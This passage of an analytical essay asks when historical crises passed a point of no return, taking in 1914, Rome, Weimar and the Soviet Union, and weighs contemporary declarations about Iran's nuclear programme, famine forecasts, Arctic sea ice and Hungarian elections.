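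Two actors relying on the same plan can also pass the point of no return on different dates. On 30 July, a halt in Belgrade required Germany to press Austria-Hungary hard, Austria-Hungary to give in, and Russia to accept the result. Suppose the chances of these steps were 60%, 70% and 60%. Britain could only ask Germany to act, so its chance of success was 25%. German leaders could decide to take the first step, so their chance was 42%. By the one-in-three standard, Britain had passed its point of no return and Germany had not.

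The wording of the question can also affect the answer. Lebow (2000) reports in *What's So Different About a Counterfactual?* that experts in the missile crisis experiments saw considerably more room for a different outcome when asked at what point war became impossible than when asked at what point peace became inevitable, although the two questions are equivalent. A historian who asks when war became inevitable in 1914 may likewise choose an earlier date than one who asks when peace became impossible.

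### The dates that survive

Germany could still change course after both December 1912 and 5 July, and seems to have tried for a few hours, so neither date was a point of no return. The structural argument may show that some great war was likely, but not that this one was unavoidable before the crisis. If Levy is right about Bethmann's telegrams, 27 July was the point of no return for Britain. The best-supported date for a continental war is 30 July, until which Germany or Russia could still have prevented it. That may be a day too early, since the tsar had ordered general mobilisation on 29 July and cancelled it the same day, and might have cancelled his second order too.

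New documents could change these dates. The diary of Kurt Riezler, Bethmann's assistant, is one of the main sources for the chancellor's thinking, but its entries for July 1914 survive on loose sheets that Riezler may have rewritten later. The original pages, if found, might show whether Bethmann's change of course was sincere. An Austro-Hungarian staff plan for occupying only Belgrade would strengthen the case for 30 July. Nobody has found full minutes of the French president's talks with the tsar in St Petersburg, which ended on the day of the ultimatum. If the two had already agreed that Russia would fight for Serbia, a halt in Belgrade was less likely to satisfy Russia. The German army's planning papers would also help, but a British air raid on Potsdam destroyed most of them in April 1945.

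## When Rome, the Weimar Republic and the Soviet Union could no longer be saved

The crisis of July 1914 lasted five weeks, which gave governments little time to regain options they had lost. A state that declines over many years may recover several times, which makes its last chance harder to date. Suppose a state's best chance of survival falls steadily from 60% to 30% over ten years, climbs back to 45% over the next five and then falls for good. If the point of no return is when this chance drops below 50% for the last time, it comes in the fourth year. With a threshold of 40%, it comes after the recovery, more than eleven years later.

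### The western Roman Empire

From 395 one emperor ruled the eastern half of the Roman Empire from Constantinople and another ruled the western half from Italy. The western government disappeared within a century, and historians have linked its end to several events:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 376–378 | Goths fleeing the Huns cross the Danube, then kill the eastern emperor Valens at Adrianople and destroy much of his army |
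| 406 | Vandals, Alans and Sueves cross the Rhine into Gaul |
| 439 | The Vandals take Carthage, the capital of Roman North Africa |
| 468 | A fleet sent by the eastern and western emperors fails to retake Africa |
| 476 | The general Odoacer deposes the last emperor in Italy |

Even the date of Rome's fall depends on how historians define it. In *Why Did Rome Fall?*, a set of short essays by four historians, Michele Salzman argues that Rome fell only when its civic institutions did. The senate held its last recorded meeting in 603. The events in the table concern a different outcome, the loss of a western government that could tax and defend several regions.

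Archaeologists have overturned many historians' belief that the Roman Empire was already failing in the fourth century because overtaxed peasants were abandoning the land, according to the website History & Policy (2006). They collected pottery fragments that modern ploughs had brought to the surface across whole regions. Because many Roman pots can be dated to within ten or twenty years, the fragments showed how many settlements there had been and when people lived in them. In most regions, archaeologists found more settlements from the fourth century than from any other period of Roman rule. The peasants may still have been poor, but a collapse in farming did not doom the empire before the invasions.

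Adrianople is a poor candidate for the West's point of no return, because the army that the Goths destroyed there in 378 belonged to the eastern empire, which survived. The battle mattered to the West mainly because a second wave of migrants followed between 405 and 408. According to History & Policy, the Romans could have dealt with each of the migrating groups if they had arrived separately. The Romans still had that chance in 378, before the second wave arrived.

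The invasions after 406 did more lasting damage because they reduced the West's tax revenue. The historian Bryan Ward-Perkins, quoted on the blog Chicago Boyz, stresses the well-being of taxpayers because their taxes paid for the empire's professional army. An invented budget shows how lost revenue removes options. Suppose a government collects 100 units of tax, spends 60 on frontier garrisons that it dares not cut, and has 40 left for a mobile army. Retaking lost provinces requires a mobile army that costs 25. If invaders take provinces worth 15 units, the government has 25 left and can still afford to retake them. If they take provinces worth 25, it has only 15 left and can't retake anything, although it still holds three-quarters of its tax base. An ally who contributes ten units makes the campaign affordable again.

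By 425, Heather writes in *Why Did Rome Fall?*, the Western Empire had lost half of its central field army, and a quarter of its provinces no longer produced revenue. It also had fewer reserves than in earlier crises. When Persia became a rival superpower in the third century, emperors paid for a larger army partly by seizing the funds of the empire's cities. This worked, but the fifth-century emperors could not seize the same money again.

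The year 406, when invaders crossed the Rhine, is too early a date for the Western Roman Empire's point of no return. During the 410s the general Constantius defeated several rival emperors and regained parts of Gaul and Spain. The Western Empire also still held North Africa, its richest region, which the invaders had not yet reached.

The loss of Carthage in 439 took away much of that revenue. In 445 the western emperor cut taxes to an eighth of their former level in two damaged African provinces that the Vandals had given back. Heather calculates in *The Fall of the Roman Empire* (2005) that the tax lost from these two provinces alone would have paid for about 18,000 infantry. East and West assembled a fleet in 441 to retake Carthage, but the eastern troops went home when the Huns attacked the Balkans. The year 439 is therefore a plausible point of no return for the western government acting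 alone, but not a certain one, because in 460 the western emperor Majorian still gathered about 300 ships in Spain to invade Africa. He lost them when the Vandals attacked them in harbour.

The last serious rescue attempt came in 468, and the eastern emperor Leo paid for most of it. According to the historian Procopius, who wrote in the following century, the commander Basiliscus anchored near Carthage and granted the Vandal king a five-day truce. The wind then changed, and the Vandals sent burning ships into the crowded fleet. The failure looks like the result of poor execution and bad luck. In 533 a smaller eastern force under Belisarius conquered the Vandal kingdom within months, so a Roman army could do it, although by then the Vandals had a weaker king.

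Retaking Africa might still not have saved the West, because by 468 other peoples controlled much of Gaul and Spain. If the fleet had a 50% chance of winning, and African revenue then had a 40% chance of keeping a western government alive for another fifty years, the combined chance was 20%. Someone who places the point of no return where the chance of survival falls below one in three would have to choose an earlier date. In their published dialogue *The Fall of Rome* (2005), Ward-Perkins and Heather discuss how much such events mattered. Replying to a reader, Heather describes 468–476 as the final unravelling of any attempt to hold a western empire together.

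Niccolai gives a more structural account, arguing that the founding of Constantinople in 330 drew wealth and trade eastwards and left the West too poor to secure its frontiers. This helps explain why the West needed rescuing, but the same shift made the East rich enough to attempt a rescue. Ward-Perkins emphasises geography, noting that a narrow stretch of sea protected the East's richest provinces from the invaders in the Balkans, while the West had no such barrier. The East survived with much the same institutions, which is good evidence that those institutions did not make collapse inevitable.

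Heather gives structural change a larger role, but places it outside the empire. Centuries of Roman trade, subsidies and warfare helped the peoples across the frontier form larger and stronger groups. Heather suggests that these groups might eventually have overcome the empire even without the Huns. This counterfactual has no time limit, so it cannot show that the West was beyond saving in any particular year.

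### The Weimar Republic

In the Weimar Republic, the German democracy founded after the First World War, the president could appoint the chancellor, dissolve the parliament (the Reichstag) and issue emergency decrees. Historians who ask when the republic was lost may mean the end of government by parliamentary majority or the later appointment of Adolf Hitler as chancellor on 30 January 1933.

Most historians regard March 1930 as the decisive turning point in the end of Weimar parliamentary government, according to *Zerstörung oder Zusammenbruch?* ("Destruction or Collapse?") (Borowsky, 2005). A coalition under a Social Democratic chancellor broke up that month over unemployment insurance. The trade unions wanted to raise contributions from 3.5% to 4% of wages, and employers wanted to cut benefits instead. The historian Karl Dietrich Erdmann concluded that parliamentary government destroyed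 itself because the parties could no longer compromise, but Eberhard Kolb thought that people around President Paul von Hindenburg had set out to destroy it.

The timing supports Kolb. In December 1929 two of Hindenburg's advisers told Heinrich Brüning, a leader of the Catholic Centre Party, that the president would soon get rid of the coalition. By January they were describing its planned replacement as "anti-parliamentary". A compromise in March might have delayed the change by only a few weeks, because Hindenburg could have removed the coalition anyway.

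But parliament had another chance that summer. Brüning, now chancellor, imposed by decree a budget that the Reichstag had rejected. The deputies cancelled the decree by 236 votes to 221, and Brüning had the Reichstag dissolved two years early. If eight deputies had switched sides, the decree would have survived and the Nazis would have stayed at 12 seats for the time being. Instead, they won 107 in the September election. Even with those eight votes, the republic might still have fallen, since an election held on schedule in 1932 would have come at the worst point of the Depression.

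By the summer of 1932, parliament had few options left. The Nazis and Communists hated each other, but together they could vote down any government:

| Reichstag election | Nazi seats | Communist seats | Combined share of seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1928 | 12 | 54 | 13% |
| September 1930 | 107 | 77 | 32% |
| July 1932 | 230 | 89 | 52% |
| November 1932 | 196 | 100 | 51% |

In November the Nazis lost two million votes, but the Communists gained enough that the two parties kept the combined majority they had won in July. Hitler was weaker, but parliament still could not govern. July 1932 is therefore a reasonable point of no return for parliamentary government in the near term, though not for democracy in the longer run.

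The historian Henry Ashby Turner argues in *Hitler's Thirty Days to Power* (1996), which David Frum reviews in the Washington Examiner's *HITLER COULD HAVE BEEN STOPPED*, that Hitler's appointment could still have been prevented after that date. Turner accepts that the republic was probably doomed, but not that Hitler was its inevitable successor. By the end of 1932 the Nazis were short of money and losing members, and the economy had begun to improve. The chancellor, General Kurt von Schleicher, was also minister of defence. Turner concludes that "no insuperable obstacles stood in the way of military rule" by a capable and ambitious general.

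Contemporaries did not expect Hitler to win either, as the historian Dan Diner says in DW's *Could Adolf Hitler's seizure of power have been prevented?* (2023). Volker Ullrich's recent history also treats the outcome as open until January 1933, according to Schweitzer Online's description of *Fateful Hours*. Contemporaries' surprise is weaker evidence than Turner's account of the alternatives, because few people knew about the secret talks. On 4 January the former chancellor Franz von Papen, whom Schleicher had pushed out of office, met Hitler at a banker's house in Cologne to discuss a joint government.

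Those who favour a structural explanation reply that Schleicher had an army but no popular support. John Reilly's 1997 review of Turner, republished by the blog *The Long View* (2014), points out that the Nazis, Communists and Social Democrats all had their own large fighting organisations. Military rule could have led to a civil war that the Nazis might have won. Peter Fritzsche gives a different structural reason, which The New York Review of Books discusses in a review of three books on the period. German conservatives wanted to replace the republic with an authoritarian government and needed the Nazis' mass support to do it. When the Nazi party declined, the conservatives hurried because they feared losing that support.

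Fritzsche's argument explains why a deal was attractive, but Hindenburg could still have refused it. Delay might have helped, since the Nazi Party's finances were poor and the economy was recovering. Reilly's objection is more serious, though it concerns what keeping Hitler out would have required and what might have followed. Whether it changes the date depends on whether a historian defines the outcome as Hitler's appointment in January or a Nazi government at any time in the next few years.

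Schleicher made the last serious attempt to save the republic. He first sought support from the trade unions and from Gregor Strasser, a leading Nazi who wanted to join a coalition. When this failed, he asked Hindenburg to dissolve the Reichstag and postpone the election beyond the constitution's limit of 60 days. Hindenburg refused. Schleicher had undermined his own request in December, when he brought down Papen by warning that a similar plan would cause a civil war the army could not win. Hindenburg had been ready to approve Papen's plan, which suggests he did not object to such a step in principle.

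Officials in the defence ministry had also considered a less drastic option. If the Reichstag had passed a vote of no confidence, Hindenburg could have kept Schleicher in office as a caretaker until the deputies agreed on a successor, which they were unlikely to do. Several German states already had caretaker governments. Schleicher's failure therefore suggests that he carried out his attempt badly and that Hindenburg was unwilling to help, more than that the attempt could not have succeeded. For Hindenburg, the point of no return for preventing Hitler's appointment came on the morning of 30 January, when he swore him in. But by then every available way of keeping Hitler out would probably have left Germany under some form of presidential or military rule.

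### The Soviet Union

The Soviet Union was a federation of fifteen republics that the Communist Party governed from Moscow. Communist rule and the union ended within months of each other in 1991, but in principle the union could have survived without communist rule, or communist governments could have survived in separate republics.

The earliest candidate for the Soviet Union's point of no return is the economic crisis that Mikhail Gorbachev inherited when he became the Party's leader in 1985. In *Armageddon Averted* (2001), the historian Stephen Kotkin writes that high oil prices hid the problems of the country's many obsolete factories during the 1970s. The price of oil fell sharply in 1986. Kotkin still thinks the system could have muddled along for years, because it had vast armed forces, a powerful secret police and almost no organised opposition. The crisis gave Soviet leaders a reason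 to change course, but it did not take away their ability to stay in power.

The reforms of 1987 to 1989 did much more to remove options. Vladislav Zubok, in *Collapse: The Fall of the Soviet Union* (2021), emphasises their effect on money. A 1987 law let state enterprises keep more of their income and pay higher wages, while the government still fixed most prices. Workers had more to spend but found little more to buy, so shortages grew. The government also collected less from the enterprises and covered much of the gap by creating money. Its budget deficit rose from about 2% of national output in 1985 to about 9% in 1988. The loss of revenue resembles Rome's, except that Soviet leaders caused it through their own policy.

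Kotkin puts more weight on the Party. The constitution gave each republic its own government and a right to leave, but these powers meant little while officials everywhere took orders from the Party's central offices. In 1988 Gorbachev dismantled much of this apparatus because he thought it was blocking reform. Competitive elections followed for a national congress in 1989 and the republics' parliaments in 1990. The republics' leaders could now claim to speak for their own voters, and Moscow had lost its usual means of controlling them.

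The two historians differ over which options Gorbachev had. Kotkin argues that the attempt to make socialism more humane broke the institutions that held the system together, so the safest way to preserve communist rule was to reform much less. Zubok takes more seriously the possibility of gradual economic reform under a firm authoritarian government, of the kind Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader from 1982 to 1984, had in mind. Either course might well have kept the Party in power beyond 1991, but it is much less certain that either could have done so until 2020, because neither had an obvious remedy for the obsolete factories.

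Even after 1989 Gorbachev could have ordered a general crackdown. Soviet troops killed protesters in Tbilisi, Baku and Vilnius, but he never committed himself to ruling by force. Communist rule passed the point of no return in August 1991 if we count every option that was physically possible, but earlier if we count only those Gorbachev would have chosen, perhaps in 1990, when the Party gave up its constitutional monopoly of power. The earlier date reflects his choices more than the limits on them.

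The last serious attempt to save the old order began on 19 August 1991, when the heads of the army and the secret police and other senior officials detained Gorbachev and declared a state of emergency. They failed to arrest Boris Yeltsin, the elected president of the Russian republic, who organised resistance from its parliament building in Moscow. The coup collapsed within three days. Its leaders made elementary mistakes, but better planning might not have been enough, because some officers were unwilling to attack the building. The failure therefore suggests both poor execution and a loss of control. Within days, Yeltsin suspended the Communist Party's activities in Russia.

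The coup also damaged the best chance of preserving the union. In a March 1991 referendum, 76% of those who voted had favoured a renewed federation, although six republics refused to organise the vote. Gorbachev had since negotiated a treaty for a looser union, which the first republics were due to sign on 20 August. The plotters acted partly to prevent the signing. After the coup, most of the remaining republics declared independence, and Yeltsin's government began taking over the union's institutions and finances.

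That autumn Gorbachev made the last attempt to save the union by reopening talks on a still looser treaty. On 25 November the republics' leaders declined to initial the text. A week later more than 90% of voters in Ukraine chose independence, and Yeltsin did not want a union without Ukraine. On 8 December the leaders of Russia, Ukraine and Belarus declared that the Soviet Union no longer existed. Better bargaining would probably not have helped Gorbachev by then, because he controlled neither the money nor the governments that had to agree. Of the failures in the three cases, this one comes closest to showing that rescue was impossible.

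The Soviet Union's point of no return also depends on how much of the union had to survive. Keeping all fifteen republics together by consent was probably impossible after Lithuania declared independence in March 1990. A union of about nine republics, including Russia and Ukraine, still had a chance until the coup of August 1991. The word "saved" also reflects the viewpoint of the union's leaders, since most Lithuanians wanted efforts to preserve it to fail.

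### What collapsed states have in common, and who is missing

In all three cases, the government lost the means of rescuing itself well before it fell. The western emperors lost their African taxes, the Reichstag lost its working majority and Gorbachev lost the Party apparatus. The western emperors then depended on the eastern emperor, the Reichstag on Hindenburg and Gorbachev on Yeltsin, none of whom they controlled. On its own, the western government may therefore have passed the point of no return in 439, although the two Roman governments together still had a chance of saving it in 468.

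Partial recoveries did not always restore what was needed to save a state. Constantius regained provinces, and with them some chance of more revenue. The Nazis' losses in the November 1932 election made Hitler easier to refuse but did not produce a parliamentary majority. A historian who follows only one measure, such as territory or votes for an extremist party, may therefore date the point of no return too early or too late.

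Attempts to solve one problem also removed options for solving others. Brüning saved his budget by dissolving the Reichstag, but the Nazis went from 12 seats to 107 in the election that followed. The August 1991 plotters wrecked a treaty that might have preserved a smaller union. These examples show that a rescue attempt can make matters worse, but not how often it does, since all three cases were chosen because they ended in collapse.

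Studying only failures can also distort how important bad execution appears. Suppose 100 governments attempt a rescue. Eighty act competently and each have a 90% chance of success, while twenty act badly and each have a 10% chance. On average, 8 of the competent attempts and 18 of the bad ones fail. A historian who studies only these 26 failures will find bad execution in 69% of them, although only a fifth of all the governments acted badly. The historian also could not learn from the failures alone that the other 74 governments survived.

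Warning signs can mislead in the same way. Even if every collapsed state had lost a quarter of its revenue, the loss might be survivable, because many other states may have lost as much and recovered. The eastern Roman Empire and the surviving democracies in Capoccia's interwar study are useful comparisons. To estimate how often states recover from a given position, a researcher has to choose cases by their condition at that time, before looking at how they ended.

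## Points of no return declared at the time and what became of them

People sometimes announce a point of no return while events are still under way. If they were usually right, it would be wrong to say that people mostly identify these points in hindsight. One successful remedy refutes a claim that the point has passed, because that claim implies that no remedy will work. A claim that the point is approaching is harder to test, because it implies that remedies still work but soon won't, which fits both a timely rescue and a later disaster.

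### Iran's nuclear programme

Most nuclear power stations need uranium that has gone through a process called enrichment, and a bomb made from uranium needs it enriched much further. Iran says it enriches uranium only for energy, but Israel has long suspected it of wanting a weapon. In October 2004, the Los Angeles Times' *Israel May Have Iran in Its Sights* reported that Israel was prepared to attack if it concluded that Iran was approaching a "point of no return". Israeli leaders then used the phrase for the next two decades:

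| Date | Speaker | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| 24 January 2005 | Meir Dagan, head of the Mossad intelligence agency | Iran will reach the point by the end of 2005 |
| 25 January 2005 | Shaul Mofaz, defence minister | Iran is at the point |
| 26 January 2005 | Shaul Mofaz | Iran will reach it within a year |
| 13 December 2005 | Dan Halutz, military chief of staff | Iran will reach it by March 2006 |
| October 2013 | Benjamin Netanyahu, prime minister | Iran has passed it |
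| 13 June 2025 | The Israeli military | Iran is approaching it |
| June 2025 | Eyal Zamir, military chief of staff | Israel had reached it |

The dates conflict partly because the speakers meant different things by "point of no return". Dagan meant the technology for enriching uranium, according to Dawn's *Mossad chief sees a nuclear Iran* (2005). Mofaz told French lawmakers that Iran was already at the point of no return on building nuclear weapons, as Dawn's *Iran at the point of no return* (2005) reported. The next day in London, he said Iran was "very close" to that point, which he defined as the enrichment of uranium (Iran Watch, *Press Conference with Israeli Defense Minister Shaul Mofaz (Excerpts)*, 2005).

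These statements were good forecasts of when Iran would learn to enrich uranium. Iran announced in April 2006 that it had enriched some to the low level that power stations use. But learning to enrich is only a step towards a bomb, and taking it doesn't show that the bomb can no longer be prevented. Halutz himself said that the threat was not immediate and expected a weapon between 2007 and 2015, according to Ynet's *Halutz*.

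Yuval Steinitz, who chaired the parliamentary committee that heard Halutz, objected to the phrase at once. Israel National News quotes him as saying that Iran's programme was "an ongoing process that can be stopped at any stage". If the phrase meant the moment when Iran would no longer need foreign help, he thought that had already passed. The interviewer suggested it could also mean the moment when bombing would become impossible because it would spread radioactivity among civilians. Steinitz replied that this was true only of reactors, and that Iran was using centrifuges. According to Steinitz, Halutz accepted the criticism and agreed to stop using the term.

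Later events support Steinitz. The Washington Times (2005) reported an Israeli warning that diplomacy would become futile within a few months. Yet under a 2015 agreement, Iran gave up most of its enriched uranium and shut down most of its centrifuges. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran later exceeded its limits, so diplomacy delayed the programme but did not end it. By then Netanyahu had already said that Iran was past the point of no return. Walz (2013), in *Netanyahu*, cites a former senior inspector, Olli Heinonen, in support of this claim, but Heinonen said only that Iran had passed the point "in a certain way".

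The statements of June 2025 were more specific. They came as Israel began a bombing campaign, which the United States later joined. According to AFP's *Israel army says had intel Iran nuclear programme* (2025), the military cited Iran's efforts to produce thousands of kilograms of enriched uranium and its fortified underground plants. Israel could still bomb the programme, but bombing might soon have stopped working. Zamir's statement that Israel had reached the point of no return and could not wait (NewsDrum, 2025) therefore makes sense as a reason to attack, which it would not if Israel had already passed that point.

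It is harder to say whether Zamir was right. The bombing destroyed or badly damaged the enrichment plants Israel knew about, but that doesn't show that an attack several months later would have failed. It is also unclear how much the bombing prevented. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), Iran had declared another plant, at Isfahan, the day before the attack. Seventeen months later, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency still did not know exactly where it was or whether it contained nuclear material.

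### The battle to feed humanity

In May 1968 Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford entomologist, published *The Population Bomb*. Smithsonian magazine's *The Book That Incited a Worldwide Fear of Overpopulation* quotes its first sentence: "The battle to feed all of humanity is over." Ehrlich believed this because he thought population was growing faster than food production. The Conversation quotes the phrase "stork had passed the plow" for this claim.

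Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968) made an unusually clear claim that the point of no return had passed. It predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now", and that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world death rate. *Paul Ehrlich*, a BBC article from the week after his death in March 2026, quotes a version that gives the period as the 1970s and 1980s, while some printings give only the 1970s. Both versions specify an outcome and a time limit, and both apply to any response anyone could try.

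Ehrlich's prediction was wrong. There were serious famines in the 1970s and 1980s, in Bangladesh, Cambodia and Ethiopia among other places, but they did not kill hundreds of millions of people, and the world death rate fell. An article hostile to Ehrlich (Genetic Literacy Project, 2026) compares 29.7 million deaths in large famines in the 1960s with 1.1 million in the 2010s. That comparison exaggerates the improvement since Ehrlich's book, because most of the 1960s deaths came from a famine in China that ended years before he wrote it.

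Ehrlich had underestimated the new wheat that farmers were already planting. Plant breeders in Mexico had developed short-stemmed varieties that yielded far more grain. India imported about 18,000 tonnes of the seed in 1966, and its wheat harvest broke records in spring 1968, just as the book came out. A page on the book-swapping site PaperBackSwap quotes Ehrlich's prediction that India "couldn't possibly feed two hundred million more people by 1980". India now feeds some 900 million more people than it did in 1968. According to the same page, Ehrlich later conceded that he had underestimated this "green revolution", and gave part of the credit for avoiding famine to lower birth rates.

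According to the Genetic Literacy Project, The New York Times' obituary called Ehrlich's predictions "premature". But the deadline Ehrlich gave passed more than thirty years ago. "Premature" would have been fair if he had set no deadline, since a famine could always come later.

### Arctic summer sea ice

Sea ice reflects most sunlight, whereas open water absorbs most of it. When ice melts, the sea takes in more heat, which melts more ice. In the early 2000s, several scientists suspected that beyond some threshold this feedback would keep the summer ice shrinking even without further warming from outside.

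Declarations of a point of no return varied widely in confidence. In a modelling study of Arctic sea ice from 1948 to 2003, Lindsay and Zhang (2005) suggested that the ice had reached a tipping point in 1989. In their account, decades of slightly warmer winters had thinned the ice, a change in the winds then flushed much of the older, thicker ice into the Atlantic, and the feedback kept the thinning going after the winds returned to normal. They believed this, but Lindsay told the University of Washington's press office that "only time will tell", and they wrote that they could state it only as a hypothesis until there were more observations.

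In September 2005, with Arctic sea ice at a record low for the time of year, The Independent ran the headline *Global warming 'past the point of no return'*. The headline was more certain than the article, in which Connor (2005) wrote that the climate may have crossed a threshold. His main source, Mark Serreze of the US National Snow and Ice Data Center (NSIDC), said the feeling was that "we are reaching a tipping point".

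In *Recovery mechanisms of Arctic summer sea ice* (2011), Tietsche, Notz and colleagues turned all the sea ice in a climate model's northern hemisphere into seawater on 1 July, then let the model run on. They chose that date to have the greatest effect, because the water would have frozen again at once with an earlier start and absorbed less sunlight with a later one. They ran the experiment three times around each of five years between 1980 and 2060.

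The feedback was not strong enough to keep the ice away. September ice cover was back to normal by the fifth year in the runs around 1980, by the fourth in those around 2000, and by the second in those around 2020 and 2040. The open sea took in extra heat in summer, but without ice to insulate it from the cold air, it lost heat much faster in autumn and winter. The air over the Arctic warmed by nearly 11°C in November, so it radiated more heat into space and less heat flowed in from the south. New ice then grew quickly, because thin ice thickens faster than thick ice.

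"Normal" here means normal for a warming climate. In the same model, the Arctic Ocean was still typically free of ice by the end of summer from 2070 onward. Tietsche and colleagues found only that one disastrous summer would not cause permanent loss, so how much ice remains depends on how warm the planet gets, and the ice could grow back if the planet cooled. This was one fairly coarse model, but other evidence agrees. NSIDC's *Does Arctic sea ice have a tipping point?* also cites a 2016 study in which the ice shrank roughly in step with carbon dioxide emissions, with no sign of a runaway loss. Serreze himself published a commentary in 2011, *Climate change*, subtitled "Rethinking the sea-ice tipping point".

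England, Polvani and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal Arctic Sea Ice Loss in the Last 20 Years*, found no statistically significant decline in September ice since 2005. Neither the headline nor most of the models' average projections would have led people to expect this pause. The researchers attribute most of it to natural variation that has temporarily offset the effect of greenhouse gases. About one in five of the model runs they examined had a pause at least as marked over the same period, and in all of those runs the decline later resumed. The 2026 minimum was 4.60 million square kilometres, tied for the tenth lowest on record according to NSIDC's *Arctic sea ice minimum ties for tenth lowest* (2026).

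This pause is good evidence against a runaway loss, but weaker evidence against Lindsay and Zhang's hypothesis that the Arctic might settle into a new state with much more open water in summer. The 20 lowest minimums on record all occurred in the last 20 years. Thoman (2026), in *Arctic 2026 Sea Ice Minimum*, notes that even the unremarkable 2026 minimum was nearly 15% below that of any year before 2007. In 2012 the climate scientist Tim Lenton argued that the ice's failure to recover from its 2007 low showed that the system had passed a tipping point, in remarks quoted by the blog Guild of Scientific Troubadours (2012). A later study, which ICCI's *Arctic Sea Ice Crossed Major Threshold of Loss in 2007* (2023) summarises, found that half of the thick, old ice disappeared between 2005 and 2007 and never returned.

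The study calls that loss essentially irreversible, but its evidence is only that the thick ice has not come back while the Arctic has stayed warm. No one has tested whether the ice would return in a cooler Arctic.

### Elections in Poland and Hungary

Viktor Orbán governed Hungary from 2010 to 2026. His party, Fidesz, rewrote the constitution and the election law, and won two-thirds of the seats in parliament four times in a row. Szelényi (2026), in *Orbán Is Gone, but His State Machine Remains*, describes how he also built a large propaganda apparatus and arranged taxes and welfare to reward supporters. In September 2022 the European Parliament called Hungary a "hybrid regime of electoral autocracy". The stronger claim that Hungarians could no longer vote Orbán out circulated more as a general impression than as a forecast with a date, and the resolution did not make it.

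In April 2026 Hungary's opposition won by a landslide. Its leader, Péter Magyar, had broken with Orbán's camp only two years before, and most opposition voters united behind his party. He was then helped by the election law, which favours the largest party so heavily that Fidesz won two-thirds of the seats with 45% of the vote in 2014. According to OSW's *Magyar's first 100 days in office* (2026), Magyar won a majority large enough to change the constitution.

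Poland is a milder case. The Law and Justice party had governed since 2015, taken control of the public broadcaster and filled the constitutional court with its own candidates. In October 2023 it again won more seats than any other party, but three opposition groups together won a majority, on a turnout of 74%. Law and Justice never had the two-thirds majority needed to rewrite the constitution, so its opponents kept more options than Orbán's did.

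These elections refute the claim that voters could not remove either government, but they don't settle whether either country can fully restore its democracy. Polish presidents allied with Law and Justice have kept vetoing the new government's laws. Szelényi pointed out in June that many of Orbán's loyalists in Hungary, including the president, were still in office. In *Can Péter Magyar Restore Hungary's Democracy?*, Scheppele (2026) considers undoing the damage harder than winning the election. The early signs are fairly good, and in *How Is Hungary's New Government Doing?*, Carothers (2026) finds the government pressing ahead despite occasional stumbles. Tageblatt's *Ungarn ein halbes Jahr nach den Wahlen* (2026) reports that the European Parliament held its first debate on the results in November. Six months is too short a time to tell whether Hungary can fully restore its democracy.

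### How the declarations went wrong

The errors differ in kind, and it would have been possible to catch some of them at the time:

| Error | Example | What might have exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong mechanism | Runaway loss of sea ice | Removing the ice in a model, as Tietsche and colleagues did |
| Overlooked option | Ehrlich's claim that no crash programme could help | Harvest figures from places already growing the new wheat |
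| Option that appeared later | The belief that Hungarians could not vote Orbán out | Probably nothing, since Magyar's party was not yet a contender in 2022 |
| Vague outcome | Iran's "point of no return" in 2005 | Asking who would no longer be able to prevent what |
| Warning that prompted a rescue | Possibly some of the warnings about Iran | Comparing them with similar warnings that people ignored |

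One case can involve several errors. People who thought Orbán unbeatable failed to foresee a new rival and overlooked how much his own election law would help any single party that overtook him. The law's effect was visible in 2022, and Fidesz's opponents had complained about the law for years.

Leaving the outcome vague is the worst of these errors for anyone trying to learn from the record, because the speaker can never be proved wrong. The 2005 claims about Iran came true within months if they meant that Iran would learn how to enrich uranium, knowledge that bombing cannot undo. But if they meant a nuclear weapon, Iran is still not known to have one.

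### Warnings that prevent what they predict

In 1898 the chemist William Crookes warned that within about thirty years the world would run short of wheat, because farmers were using up the natural deposits of nitrogen fertiliser. He urged chemists to find a way to make fertiliser from nitrogen in the air. Fritz Haber demonstrated a method in 1909, a German factory was using it by 1913, and the shortage Crookes predicted did not happen.

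Crookes may have been right that the shortage was coming, and his speech may have helped prevent it. But chemists had other reasons to work on the problem, because nitrogen compounds were valuable and armies needed them for explosives. Judging the warning therefore requires another counterfactual about what would have happened if Crookes had kept quiet.

Ehrlich can't defend *The Population Bomb* by saying that its warning averted famine. If the book persuaded people to have fewer children and this prevented famine, then something could still be done in 1968, and the book was wrong to say otherwise. A warning that leads people to avert a disaster can have been correct only if it said the point of no return was approaching, not that it had passed.

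Preventing disasters can make a forecaster look less accurate than they were. Suppose somebody issues 100 warnings of an approaching point of no return, and half are correct, meaning that disaster will follow if nobody acts. People act on 80 of the 100 without being able to tell which are correct, and action prevents the disaster nine times out of ten. Of the 50 correct warnings, people act on 40, and 4 of those still end in disaster. They ignore the other 10, and all 10 end in disaster. In total, 14 of the 100 warnings are followed by disaster. A forecaster who was right only 14% of the time and whom everybody ignored would have the same record.

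Counting just the warnings that nobody acted on gives the right answer only if people ignore warnings at random. They do in the example, where 10 of the 20 ignored warnings ended in disaster, which gives the correct figure of 50%. Real governments tend to ignore the warnings they find least convincing, and if they have any judgement, those will be wrong more often than the rest.

People who issue warnings also know that they can influence events. Mofaz followed his claim about Iran with a call for sanctions and inspections, and a deadline a year away makes a stronger case for sanctions than one ten years away. A speaker may therefore have reason to give an early date even without believing it. (Climate campaigners face a similar choice when they set deadlines for cutting emissions.)

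Believing that a point of no return has already passed can discourage people from trying to change course. If enough Hungarian voters had concluded that elections were useless and stayed home, Orbán might have won again, and the result would have seemed to prove them right.

### Crossings that people recognised at the time

Airline pilots recognise a point of no return on almost every flight. As the aircraft accelerates along the runway, it reaches the take-off decision speed, or V1, beyond which the crew can no longer count on stopping before the end. The pilots calculate V1 beforehand from the aircraft's weight, the runway and the weather, and one of them or an automatic voice calls it out when the aircraft reaches it. If an engine fails after that, they normally still take off and then come back to land.

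A simplified example shows what goes into the number. Suppose the runway is 2,500 metres long, the aircraft gains 2 metres per second every second, the crew needs two seconds to react, and the brakes then slow the aircraft by 3 metres per second every second. An aircraft that reaches speed v before the crew reacts uses a total distance of

v²/4 + 2v + v²/6

and this equals 2,500 metres when v is 75 metres per second, or 146 knots. If rain reduces the braking to 2 metres per second every second, the speed falls to 134 knots. Airlines also make sure that the aircraft can still get off the ground from V1 with one engine out, so the crew loses the option of stopping only once it can rely on the option of flying.

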